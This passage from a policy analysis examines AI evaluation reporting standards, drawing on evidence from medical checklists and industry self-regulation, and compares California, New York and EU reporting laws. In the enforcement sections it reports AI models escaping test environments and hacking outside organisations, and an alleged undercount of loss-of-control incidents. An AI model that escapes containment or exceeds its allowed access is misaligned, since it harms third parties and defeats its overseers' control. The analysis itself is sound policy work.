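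An evaluator's findings can also go out of date, as the changes to Claude Opus 5.5's filters showed. Before giving much weight to an evaluator's name, a reader should look for the evaluator's own report and check which version it tested, who paid, and whether the findings rest on redacted evidence. A completed AEF-1 checklist can put some of this information in one place, while a signed attestation about withheld details has a narrower scope.

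### Who should choose and pay the evaluator

Even with better disclosure, developers still choose who assesses them, and most of the evaluators in this section depend on an invitation. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), claims about AI safety still rely entirely on companies' own tests or on assessors that the companies selected. "Entirely" is too strong, since national institutes also test models. The Federation proposes a clearinghouse that would accredit and fund evaluators.

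A funding plan published by Tech Policy Press takes as its model Germany's TÜV organisations, inspection bodies that grew out of efforts to prevent steam boiler explosions. The plan's aim is to have trusted assessors for general-purpose AI in place before a disaster forces governments to create them.

Either scheme could address problems that AEF-1 cannot. An evaluator paid from a common fund would have less reason to worry about a particular donor's investments or about displeasing a developer. If the fund also assigned the evaluators, a developer could not choose a lenient one. But accreditation needs agreed methods to test applicants against, and Cotra is right that few exist for the gravest risks. Qualified people are also scarce, and a new funding body would not remove the conflicts of interest created by their friendships and former jobs. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting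 Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could do more to protect AI companies than the public. That could happen if companies used accreditation to deflect criticism.

A clearinghouse could pay for an evaluator that a company had turned away, but the evaluator would still need the company's consent or a legal right of access to examine an unreleased model or internal records.

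## Whether endorsement improved reporting in other fields

STREAM has no known institutional endorsers, so evidence on what endorsement achieves must come from older standards. Medicine offers the most evidence, because many journals publish clinical trials and only some endorse a reporting checklist. Researchers have also studied a pollution programme in the chemical industry and a privacy seal for websites. Both aimed to improve companies' behaviour rather than their reports, but they are useful examples of endorsers that rarely or never punished anyone.

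### How medical journals endorse CONSORT

CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials) is a checklist for reports of randomised trials, which assign treatments by chance. A group of trial researchers, statisticians and journal editors published the first version in 1996. *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sets out the current version, which has 30 items. McCaslin and colleagues cite CONSORT as a standard that helped its field, though they warn that not all such lessons will carry over to AI.

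Endorsement can mean very different things. In *Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting*, Turner, Shamseer and colleagues (2012) counted a journal as an endorser if it had published an editorial supporting CONSORT, required or recommended in its instructions that authors follow CONSORT, or required authors to submit a completed checklist. More than 600 journals had endorsed CONSORT by then.

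Journals have far more power over authors than STREAM's supporters have over developers, because a journal can reject a trial report that ignores the CONSORT checklist. Many journals barely use this power. About three-quarters of the 148 journals in *Describing the landscape of nutrition- and diet-related randomized controlled trials* (2025) endorsed CONSORT in their instructions to authors. But only six of the 43 journals in *Family medicine journals’ endorsement of reporting guidelines and clinical trial registration* (2024) required authors to follow it. Of the 20 high-impact journals in *EQUATOR reporting guideline use and editorial enforcement in four medical specialties* (2026), which covers other specialties, three had a mandatory checklist and six only referred authors to general recommendations from an editors' committee.

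### The 2012 Cochrane review

Turner and colleagues were summarising a review they had done for Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence. The review covered 50 evaluations, which together had checked 16,604 trial reports against the 1996 or 2001 version of CONSORT. Twenty-nine of the evaluations allowed a comparison between endorsing and non-endorsing journals. The reviewers measured completeness in 27 ways: the 22 items on the 2001 checklist, four more detailed items on who knew which treatment each patient was getting, and a total score.

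Endorsing journals did better on 25 of the 27 measures, but only five of the differences, including the one in total score, were statistically significant at the strict 1% level the reviewers chose. The table gives the other four and, for contrast, the two measures on which endorsing journals did no better. A ratio of 1.81 means the share of reports with adequate detail was 81% higher in endorsing journals.

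| Detail in the trial report | Ratio, endorsing to non-endorsing journals (99% interval) | Trial reports compared |
|---|---|---|
| How the organisers kept upcoming treatment assignments secret | 1.81 (1.25 to 2.61) | 2,396 |
| How they decided the number of participants | 1.61 (1.13 to 2.29) | 1,843 |
| How they produced the random sequence | 1.59 (1.38 to 1.84) | 2,231 |
| The scientific reason for the trial | 1.07 (1.01 to 1.14) | 513 |
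| The treatments | 1.00 (0.95 to 1.05) | 638 |
| Who could take part | 0.95 (0.56 to 1.62) | 683 |

The largest differences are in technical details that authors can easily leave out. Most authors probably describe the treatments even without a checklist. If STREAM worked the same way, endorsement would most improve the reporting of details such as elicitation and do little to improve the reporting of headline scores.

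The review cannot establish that endorsement caused the differences, because none of the evaluations randomly assigned journals to endorse CONSORT. Journals that endorse it may also have stricter editors or attract more careful authors. Many of the evaluations were of low or unclear quality, and three members of the review team lead the CONSORT group. Turner and colleagues could not determine which journals checked that authors followed the checklist, so their averages combine journals that enforced CONSORT with journals that only mentioned it, and may understate the effect of enforcement.

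Later work has not settled the question. Hopewell and colleagues, who include two of the 2012 reviewers, still write that a causal effect "cannot be proven". According to *Endorsements of five reporting guidelines for biomedical research* (2024), a review of nine other reporting guidelines reached no clear conclusion about endorsement. *Assessing reporting quality of randomized controlled trial abstracts in psychiatry* (2017) found that abstracts became more complete after the CONSORT group published a checklist for them, and the average score rose from 38% to 45%. But the later scores were almost the same in journals that endorsed CONSORT (45.9%) and those that did not (45.4%). Authors may have learned about the checklist elsewhere, or their reporting may have been improving anyway.

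### Asking for a checklist and checking the report

Enforcement seems to matter more than endorsement. A 2012 study followed trial abstracts in five leading medical journals before and after the CONSORT checklist for abstracts came out. *Editors’ implementation of CONSORT guidelines* (2013), a summary from the European Association of Science Editors, reports that abstracts improved in journals with a specific policy for applying the checklist, and that publicity alone was generally ineffective. In the journals with such a policy, the average abstract immediately gained 1.5 of the nine items the researchers counted. The three journals without one showed no similar change, although two of them, *The BMJ* and *JAMA*, had adopted the main CONSORT checklist in the 1990s.

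A requirement can also fail if nobody enforces it. Hair, Macleod and colleagues (2019), in *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance*, tested this with ARRIVE, a widely endorsed checklist for reporting animal research. Between March and June 2015, they randomly divided 1,689 manuscripts submitted to the journal *PLOS ONE* into two groups. One group went through the normal process. For the other, authors had to complete an ARRIVE checklist, giving the page where their manuscript covered each item.

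The journal told these authors that their manuscripts could not advance without the checklist, but it advanced a manuscript anyway if the authors did not answer a second request. Nobody compared the completed checklists with the manuscripts. The journal accepted 672 manuscripts, 340 from the normal group and 332 from the checklist group. Trained reviewers graded them without knowing which group each came from.

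None of the 672 manuscripts fully complied with ARRIVE. Full compliance meant satisfying all 38 parts of the checklist, an all-or-nothing test like the one STREAM sets for a sufficient report, so this result could have hidden a large improvement. But partial scores also barely differed, with the median manuscript meeting 36.8% of the relevant parts in the normal group and 39.5% in the checklist group. Only one part clearly improved. The conditions in which the animals lived were adequately described in 74.1% of manuscripts in the checklist group, compared with 52.1% in the normal group. Requesting the checklist also added about three days to the time manuscripts spent in the editorial office.

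Authors returned the checklist for all but 31 of the 332 accepted manuscripts in that group, and excluding those 31 did not change the pattern. The authors had filled in a form without making their papers much more complete. STREAM's template is less prone to this problem because it asks developers for the details themselves rather than page numbers. Someone would still have to check whether the answers were adequate.

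The ARRIVE trial also shows how hard that checking can be. Hair and colleagues turned the checklist into 108 questions, about the number of items in STREAM's expanded checklist. Pairs of reviewers agreed on at least 80% of the questions for 72% of the manuscripts, but on one question they agreed less often than expected by chance. Hair and colleagues suggest shorter checklists that focus on the most important items.

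A shorter list helps only if the right people do the checking. Speich, Mann and colleagues (2023), in *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness*, emailed peer reviewers a list of ten important and often neglected CONSORT items and asked them to check for each one. The published articles adequately reported 69.3% of the items on average, compared with 66.6% for articles whose reviewers got no email. The difference could easily be due to chance. A second trial, on plans for future studies, found almost no difference.

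A more demanding check worked better. *Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting* (Blanco, Schroter and colleagues, 2020) describes one at the journal *BMJ Open*. A researcher who knew CONSORT well checked manuscripts for eight core items and wrote specific requests for whatever was missing, which the editor sent to the authors with the usual reviews. The manuscripts then adequately reported an average of 7.0 of the eight items, compared with 5.7 for manuscripts that had only the usual reviews. The check took an average of 87 minutes per manuscript.

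That trial covered only 24 manuscripts at one journal, and the true benefit could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3 to 2.6 items. But its result is consistent with the study of abstracts. In both cases, authors received instructions from a journal whose approval they needed.

### Responsible Care, a scheme that never expelled anyone

The US chemical industry's main trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, had a similar power over its members but did not use it. In 1989 it created a programme called Responsible Care. Public trust in the industry had fallen sharply, partly because of an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, that killed thousands of people. Every member had to adopt the programme's ten principles and more than 100 management practices, but these left companies a great deal of freedom. For example, members had to keep reducing their waste, but each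 decided by how much.

Each company assessed its own progress every year and its chief executive signed the result, but no outsider had to check it. The association's policy was to expel companies that persistently ignored the programme, but it had never done so when King and Lenox published *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* in 2000. One member of the association's board described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Competition law also limited the penalties that rival companies could agree to impose on one another.

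King and Lenox used data on toxic emissions that US law required factories to report. The data covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each facility with others of similar size in the same line of business.

Firms that polluted more than comparable firms were more likely to be members when the programme began. So were large firms and those with well-known names, which had most to lose from the industry's bad reputation. King and Lenox found no evidence that members then reduced their pollution faster than other firms. Some of their analyses suggested that members improved more slowly, but this result was no longer statistically significant once they allowed for lasting differences between firms. They measured only emissions, so the programme may have helped in other areas, such as emergency planning.

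The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, but that trend alone does not show that Responsible Care succeeded. As AI model reports grow longer, readers could easily mistake that general trend for an effect of endorsement.

King and Lenox contrast the programme with one run by American nuclear power companies. A government regulator backed that scheme. The industry body twice passed its assessments of members to the regulator, and one of these cases ended in a shutdown order. King and Lenox suggest that voluntary schemes may need penalties from well-informed outsiders, such as regulators or independent certifiers, though they acknowledge that they studied only one programme in detail.

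Responsible Care later became stricter, with mandatory compliance and auditing, according to the trade journalist Basta. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King writes that, according to a federal report, his research with Lenox directly helped improve the programme. The new rules address the weakness King and Lenox had identified, but this does not show that members' pollution then fell faster.

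### TRUSTe and adverse selection

Responsible Care attracted some of the companies that most needed a better reputation, a problem economists call adverse selection. A dubious company may gain more from a seal of approval than a company people already trust, and it can get the seal if the issuer checks too little.

TRUSTe sold privacy seals to websites for up to $7,999 a year. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) examined about half a million popular sites to see whether those with the seal were safer. Edelman's data came from SiteAdvisor, a company he advised. Its software gave each site a separate email address to see how much junk mail followed, and installed the site's downloads to look for spyware.

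Of 924 sites with the TRUSTe seal, 50 were untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's measure, or 5.4%. The figure for sites without the seal was 2.5%. Edelman explains that a seal should increase a visitor's trust only if

P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy).

For the seal to indicate trustworthiness, trustworthy sites must be more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. In Edelman's counts, 0.17% of trustworthy sites had the seal, compared with 0.38% of untrustworthy ones. A visitor who knew only these figures should have trusted a site slightly less after seeing the seal. The pattern remained when Edelman allowed for sites' popularity, and when he looked only at sites with sign-up forms or downloads, which had more ways to fail the tests.

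TRUSTe (2006) had rejected the conclusions of an earlier draft, replying that 12% of applicants failed to get the seal and that every successful applicant had to make changes first. Both statements are compatible with Edelman's result, because applicants could have been so much worse than average that they remained worse after the changes. A better defence is that TRUSTe's rules did not forbid some of the practices SiteAdvisor looked for, such as sending large amounts of email. A site could therefore obey the rules and still fail Edelman's test, though few visitors would have known that the seal did not cover these practices.

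TRUSTe could withdraw a seal, but it reported doing so only twice in its first ten years. It concluded that none of the 3,416 complaints it had received since January 2003 required a site to change anything, lose its seal or undergo an on-site audit. TRUSTe had little financial reason to be strict, because it lost a fee whenever it turned a site away.

The US Federal Trade Commission supported private seals in 1999 as an alternative to broad regulation of online privacy. It later took action against TRUSTe, alleging that between 2006 and 2013 the company had skipped more than 1,000 of the annual checks it had promised (FTC, 2015). TRUSTe paid $200,000 to settle, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (2014). Its chief executive called the problems isolated and said the company had carried out most of its reviews.

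BBBOnLine, part of the Better Business Bureau, offered a rival seal that required a more detailed evaluation. In Edelman's data, three of the 287 sites with this seal (about 1%) were untrustworthy, but the sample is too small to conclude that they were safer than other sites. BBBOnLine's checks were slow, few sites joined, and it eventually stopped taking applications. A strict scheme may give better information about its members but struggle to attract them.

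Voluntary AI schemes do not yet show the same pattern of membership. The three companies with the highest grades in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index have all filed Hiroshima reports, while Meta and xAI had not filed any by November. But TRUSTe also began with reputable members. By Edelman's estimate, none of the 28 sites it had certified by January 1998 were untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of 1,554 sites in January 2006. He had to judge the early members by their later behaviour, so the trend is approximate. He suggests that the first members gave the seal a good reputation, which less trustworthy sites could later exploit.

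The risk that developers join only for appearances is greatest for schemes that offer a logo or a place on a list. Such developers would gain less from STREAM, because completing its template would require them to publish facts that might reveal weak tests.

### What is different about AI

The small number of frontier developers makes it hard to measure what endorsement does. Turner and colleagues had thousands of trial reports to draw on, while the Future of Life Institute's index covers nine companies. With so few companies, researchers would struggle to separate STREAM's effect from that of other pressures on developers.

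In other ways, having few major developers helps. King and Lenox cite the theory that cooperation is easier in a small group because one or two members may benefit enough to bear most of the cost. Specialists can also read every major developer's reports and easily spot a company that ignores a standard.

The lack of a journal is a more serious difference, because a developer publishes its model report on its own website and no editor can send it back for missing details. Blocking an incomplete report would be a poor substitute, since the public would then know even less about a model that might already be on sale. To have the influence that a journal has over authors, an endorser would need to control something the developer wants, such as a contract or permission to release the model, and STREAM's current supporters control neither.

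Fast releases also leave less time for corrections. McCaslin and colleagues note that developers produce model reports on "aggressive commercial schedules" and that the people who run and review the tests are often under intense time pressure. At *PLOS ONE*, by contrast, manuscripts in the normal group waited a median of 28 days between editor assignment and first decision, and revisions then took a median of 41 days.

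A useful check need not take that long. Blanco's team spent about 11 minutes on each CONSORT item. If each STREAM criterion took the same time, checking a report on ten benchmarks would take roughly 26 to 34 hours. One specialist could do that in about a week, but the developer would have to share a draft before release and be willing to add any missing information.

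## Reporting duties in Californian, New York and European law

Lawmakers, unlike STREAM's supporters, can fine a developer that does not report. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act against frontier developers since August 2026. All three laws require developers to write about catastrophic risks, but none specifies exactly how to report a test.

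### What each law requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, after vetoing a much broader bill the year before. A California State Assembly analysis called the new bill "very light-touch" because it relies on transparency, but the law firm DLA Piper expected it to be the broadest public transparency law for AI developers in the United States (*California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models*, 2025).

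California's SB 53 covers anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 calculations (full text in AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Its heavier duties apply to "large developers", defined as those whose corporate group had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish a framework explaining how it handles catastrophic risks, such as a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The developer chooses which commitments to include in its framework but must then follow them.

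A developer must also publish a report no later than the day it releases a new model. Smaller developers only have to give basic facts, such as the release date and intended uses. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, and say how much outside evaluators were involved. A model card can serve as this report.

If SB 53 had applied in March 2025, Google would have struggled to justify publishing the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card late. The law has no exception for "experimental" releases as such. It exempts access given mainly to develop or evaluate a model, but that purpose is hard to claim for a model open to the general public.

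Some information goes only to California's Office of Emergency Services. Large developers send it summaries of their assessments of risks from internal use, normally every three months. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The public cannot obtain these documents under the state's public records law, though from 2027 the office must publish a yearly anonymised report on incidents.

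Delaney and colleagues call New York's text "substantially identical" to California's, though the original version differed. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it, objecting that the original imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments, which she signed in March 2026, replaced a test based on training costs with California's thresholds and gave the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to write and enforce rules.

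The EU AI Act has a lower threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 calculations poses "systemic risk" and requires its provider to assess and reduce that risk. The European Commission's Code of Practice describes one way to comply. Companies that sign its *Safety & Security Chapter* commit to adopting a safety framework, completing a full risk assessment before putting a model on the market, and reporting to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

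Signing the Code is voluntary. A company that refuses to sign must show the Commission in some other way that it meets the same duties under the AI Act, and can still be fined if it fails to meet them.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those training models with more than 10^26 calculations; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Providers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 calculations |
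| Main documents | Safety framework, release report, internal-use summaries, incident reports | Largely the same | Under the Code, a safety framework, a report on each model and incident reports |
| Public | Framework; release report with summaries of risk assessments and results | Largely the same | Under the Code, summaries where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk |
| Authorities only | Internal-use summaries and incident reports | Largely the same | Under the Code, full frameworks and model reports |
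| Dates | In force since 1 January 2026 | In force from 1 January 2027 | Enforceable since 2 August 2026; models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 |
| Penalties | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers | Lower than in the original bill | Up to 3% of yearly sales |

The revenue test for New York comes from the National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026), and the European transition date from the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

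The penalties differ greatly in size. For a company with revenue of $500 million, just enough to count as large in California, 3% of sales would be $15 million. California's penalty clause does not mention smaller frontier developers, although they must also publish a basic report.

### One biological test result under each law

Suppose a large developer tests a new model on a virology benchmark where experts average 22%. The model scores 50% under standard conditions and 65% with additional software.

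In California, the developer would have to summarise the assessment and its results in the release report. SB 53 does not define "summary", so the developer might write only that the model had reached the company's threshold for biological risk and that the company had added safeguards. The law does not specifically require the scores, the number of questions, the elicitation methods or the expert baseline, all of which STREAM calls for.

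If the developer blacked out the scores, it would have to describe and justify the redaction and keep the full text for five years. The redaction rule would not apply if the developer wrote a summary that left the scores out. METR encountered the same limit when it reviewed Anthropic's redactions.

SB 53 is stricter about falsehoods. A developer that published the 50% and claimed it was the model's highest score would be making a false statement about catastrophic risk and could face a penalty. The case is harder if the developer published the 50% and didn't mention the other test, because the attorney general, the only official who can sue for the penalty, would have to persuade a court that the report was materially misleading. The law also excuses good-faith statements that were reasonable at the time.

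From January, a developer could write much the same summary for New York, but the state's Department of Financial Services might use its rule-making power to require the scores and test conditions. No Californian agency has comparable power over what release reports contain.

In Europe, a developer that had signed the Code would report to the AI Office and justify in detail why it accepted the remaining risk. Full evaluations must also meet quality requirements in an appendix to the Code. Officials would therefore probably learn more than the Californian public. They might still not be able to compare the developer's results with a competitor's, because one company could report scores obtained with additional software and the other scores obtained without it.

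GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published in October 2026, concludes that the rules leave developers "considerable discretion" over how they evaluate biological risks, document them and communicate them to the AI Office. Methods, baselines and formats differ between companies. Developers have also paid less consistent attention to versions offered only to approved customers, such as Claude Mythos 5.2, whose biological risks may differ from those of the public version.

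GovAI recommends that companies use a standard format to report how much a model helps people with dangerous biological tasks, and that they name a response for each danger threshold. Some of its nine recommendations would need new guidance from the AI Office or a revised Code. GovAI staff helped write STREAM, so GovAI's support for standard formats is unsurprising, but Reed and colleagues found similar differences between companies in the public reports they graded.

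### One report on models used inside the company

A developer that trains a dangerous model but keeps it for its own staff never has to publish the report SB 53 requires, because that report is due only when a model is released. The confidential summaries are supposed to cover internal use, but the law specifies little about their contents.

Delaney and colleagues, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organisation, propose a single report that would satisfy California, New York and the EU. A developer would first assess whether an internal system is riskier than anything it has released, for example because it is more capable or has fewer safeguards. If so, the developer would check whether its previous argument for the system's safety still holds. If important parts of that argument no longer held, it would send a full update within 14 days. Otherwise, it would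 file a routine report every three months.

The report would have to present the strongest objections to its own conclusions and explain why any expected evidence is missing. Details of defences against malicious employees would go to regulators in a confidential annex, because an employee planning to steal a model could use them. These requirements go beyond the legal minimum, so a regulator could not penalise a company merely for ignoring the proposal.

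The proposal would save companies work and make their reports easier to compare, but not easier to check. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) notes that outsiders can struggle to confirm such a report without access to the company's models and systems. It also points out that SB 53 does not require outside evaluation. On this point, large developers need only describe their approach to using outside assessors.

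### Enforcement in California

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, made the first prominent allegation under SB 53. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports the group's claim that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times.

OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to comply with SB 53. In it, the company promised to assess every new model for four types of risk (hacking, mass-casualty weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control) and assign each a tier from one to three. OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6, the full GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any tiers.

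OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied. It said its approach was still founded on its older Preparedness Framework, under which it had published test results for these models, and that the newer document explained how its practices fitted the legal requirements. This answer is reasonable for hacking and weapons, which the older framework also covers, but weaker for loss of control, which the older framework does not assess, according to the Midas Project. OpenAI may have broken its own framework if it never assigned the tiers, and if it assigned them privately, it would still have to explain why it left those results out of its release reports. The maximum penalty for three violations would be $3 million.

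In July 2026, another case exposed a gap in the law when OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The state said that the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. Two require death or injury, and a third requires harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as involving more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to evade controls, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke such deception.

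OpenAI disclosed the hack voluntarily. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the company asked California in August to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. OpenAI had opposed the law before it passed, and it was the first major developer to request changes. It wanted the extension to cover conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and expose confidential information, which closely matches its own incident.

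California does not appear to have sought a penalty under SB 53 by early December 2026. But in November, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the hack under the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance rules, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, so a breach of SB 53 could in principle support such a claim. The penalty is only $2,500 per violation, but Bonta also wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits it made from them.

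The complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of AI agents during testing, but had disclosed only 27 publicly. If true, this is an example of the selective reporting that McCaslin and colleagues feared, though it concerns incidents rather than benchmark scores. No court has tested the allegation yet. OpenAI's spokesperson told the Associated Press that the suit singled out the company for a problem every major AI developer had identified, and that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

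Investigators got the larger figure by asking for it. Under a voluntary standard, nobody has the authority to request such information, and that authority may matter more to enforcement than the size of SB 53's fines.

### Enforcement in Europe

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. On 14 October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said that the office had requested information about security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. She did not name the recipients, but Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic's models had also broken into three outside organisations during testing. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reported that both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily,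 but that the AI Office considered them insufficient.

No company has been fined, but Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations could begin in December or January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

The outcome may depend on an exemption for research. Some lawyers doubt that the AI Act covers these incidents, because they happened while the companies were testing models. But officials may argue that the companies failed to assess the risks of their internal research. If the lawyers are right, the Act could require a careful account of a model's risks at release without covering what the model did in testing a month earlier.

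### Government access before release

The US federal government instead set up a voluntary framework in June 2026 through an executive order, EO 14409. Under it, officials test models for advanced hacking abilities. If a model crosses a classified threshold, they ask its developer for access for up to 30 days before it goes to a first group of "trusted partners", which can include companies that run critical infrastructure.

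The government can therefore examine a model directly, which gives it better evidence than any summary a developer writes. But the public knows neither the tests nor the score that triggers the request. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for letting the director of the National Security Agency both set the standard and decide which models meet it, with no outside check. The order also has no public criteria for choosing trusted partners.

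There are good reasons to classify detailed tests of hacking ability, but less reason to hide who reviewed the methods or what qualifies a company as a trusted partner. The Federation proposes that federally funded research centres with security clearances assess the standards, and that NIST publish the criteria for partners. This would make decisions about standards and partners more credible, but would not give readers of model cards any more test results.

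The framework would not help with the virology result either, because its benchmarks cover only hacking. Under SB 53, the public would at least get a summary.

### Arguments for and against mandates

The best argument for a legal duty is that it applies to companies that would never volunteer, such as those that stayed out of the Foundation Model Transparency Index or the Hiroshima framework. California's legislature gave a similar reason when it passed SB 53, finding that not all developers were reporting consistently or in enough detail, and that public authorities and citizens needed "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting".

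A law can also punish lies and protect people who expose them. SB 53 prohibits developers from retaliating against risk staff who report violations to the attorney general. Under STREAM, a developer that hid its highest score would risk only embarrassment if someone found out.

Critics worry that a law will fix immature methods in place. The EU's computing threshold shows how quickly a legal rule can become outdated. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies, but warned that hundreds of models could pass the 10^25 threshold within a few years, many of them far from the frontier. A mandatory biological benchmark could become outdated even faster, since models had already reached the ceiling on most public ones by 2025.

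This objection applies less to reporting than to testing. A duty to state the number of questions and the margin of error would still make sense if every current benchmark disappeared. Lawmakers can also schedule revisions. The Code's drafters recommended a review about every two years, and California's Department of Technology must reconsider SB 53's main definitions annually. SB 53 prescribes almost no methods, but that leaves developers to choose their own.

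A second problem with that freedom is that developers can reduce their risk of breaking commitments by promising less. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, says of SB 53's approach to safety policies, "It’s totally up to them to choose what the rules are." OpenAI would have been safer from his complaint if it had never mentioned risk tiers. Lawyers may advise other companies to keep their frameworks vague and to omit from their model cards any statement that a court might later find misleading.

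Minimal compliance is not yet the norm among the leading developers. Anthropic's 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.8 is far longer than SB 53 requires, and OpenAI continues to publish detailed cards. But the law would let either company cut its cards to a few pages. The larger risk may be that customers and journalists assume a short summary is adequate because it meets the legal requirements.

Cost is a weaker objection for the companies that these laws mainly target. A company with more than $500 million in revenue can afford to write a report, and California accepts a model card the company would have written anyway. Complying with different rules in many jurisdictions would be more burdensome, so New York's decision to follow California matters. Regulators also need money to hire people to read the companies' reports, and the Code's drafters wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100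 people for this reason.

### How a voluntary standard can supply the detail

Under SB 53, a large developer can make a voluntary standard binding on itself by committing to it in its framework, which the law requires it to follow. The framework must describe the developer's approach to incorporating national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". STREAM is none of these yet, but a developer could still promise in its framework to report biological benchmarks according to STREAM's first version. If a report then omitted the required expert baseline, the developer could face a penalty of up to $1 million.

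A developer has an obvious reason not to make that promise, but an influential endorser, such as a large customer, could ask for it. That would be more useful than asking for a general statement of support, because the attorney general could enforce the promise.

Regulators can also act without a developer's consent. New York's Department of Financial Services could base a rule on some of STREAM's criteria, and the AI Office could recommend them in guidance on the Code. Both would do better to start with the simplest criteria, such as reporting the model version, test conditions, uncertainty and baseline. A legal duty to forecast a model's abilities six months ahead would be much harder to enforce fairly.

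Confidential reporting could also help if few bodies are willing to sign the attestations that STREAM asks for. A developer that already reports to the AI Office could give it the full prompts and test logs, and publish the rest. Readers would benefit only if the office publicly confirmed that it had received the material and said whether it agreed with the developer's summary.
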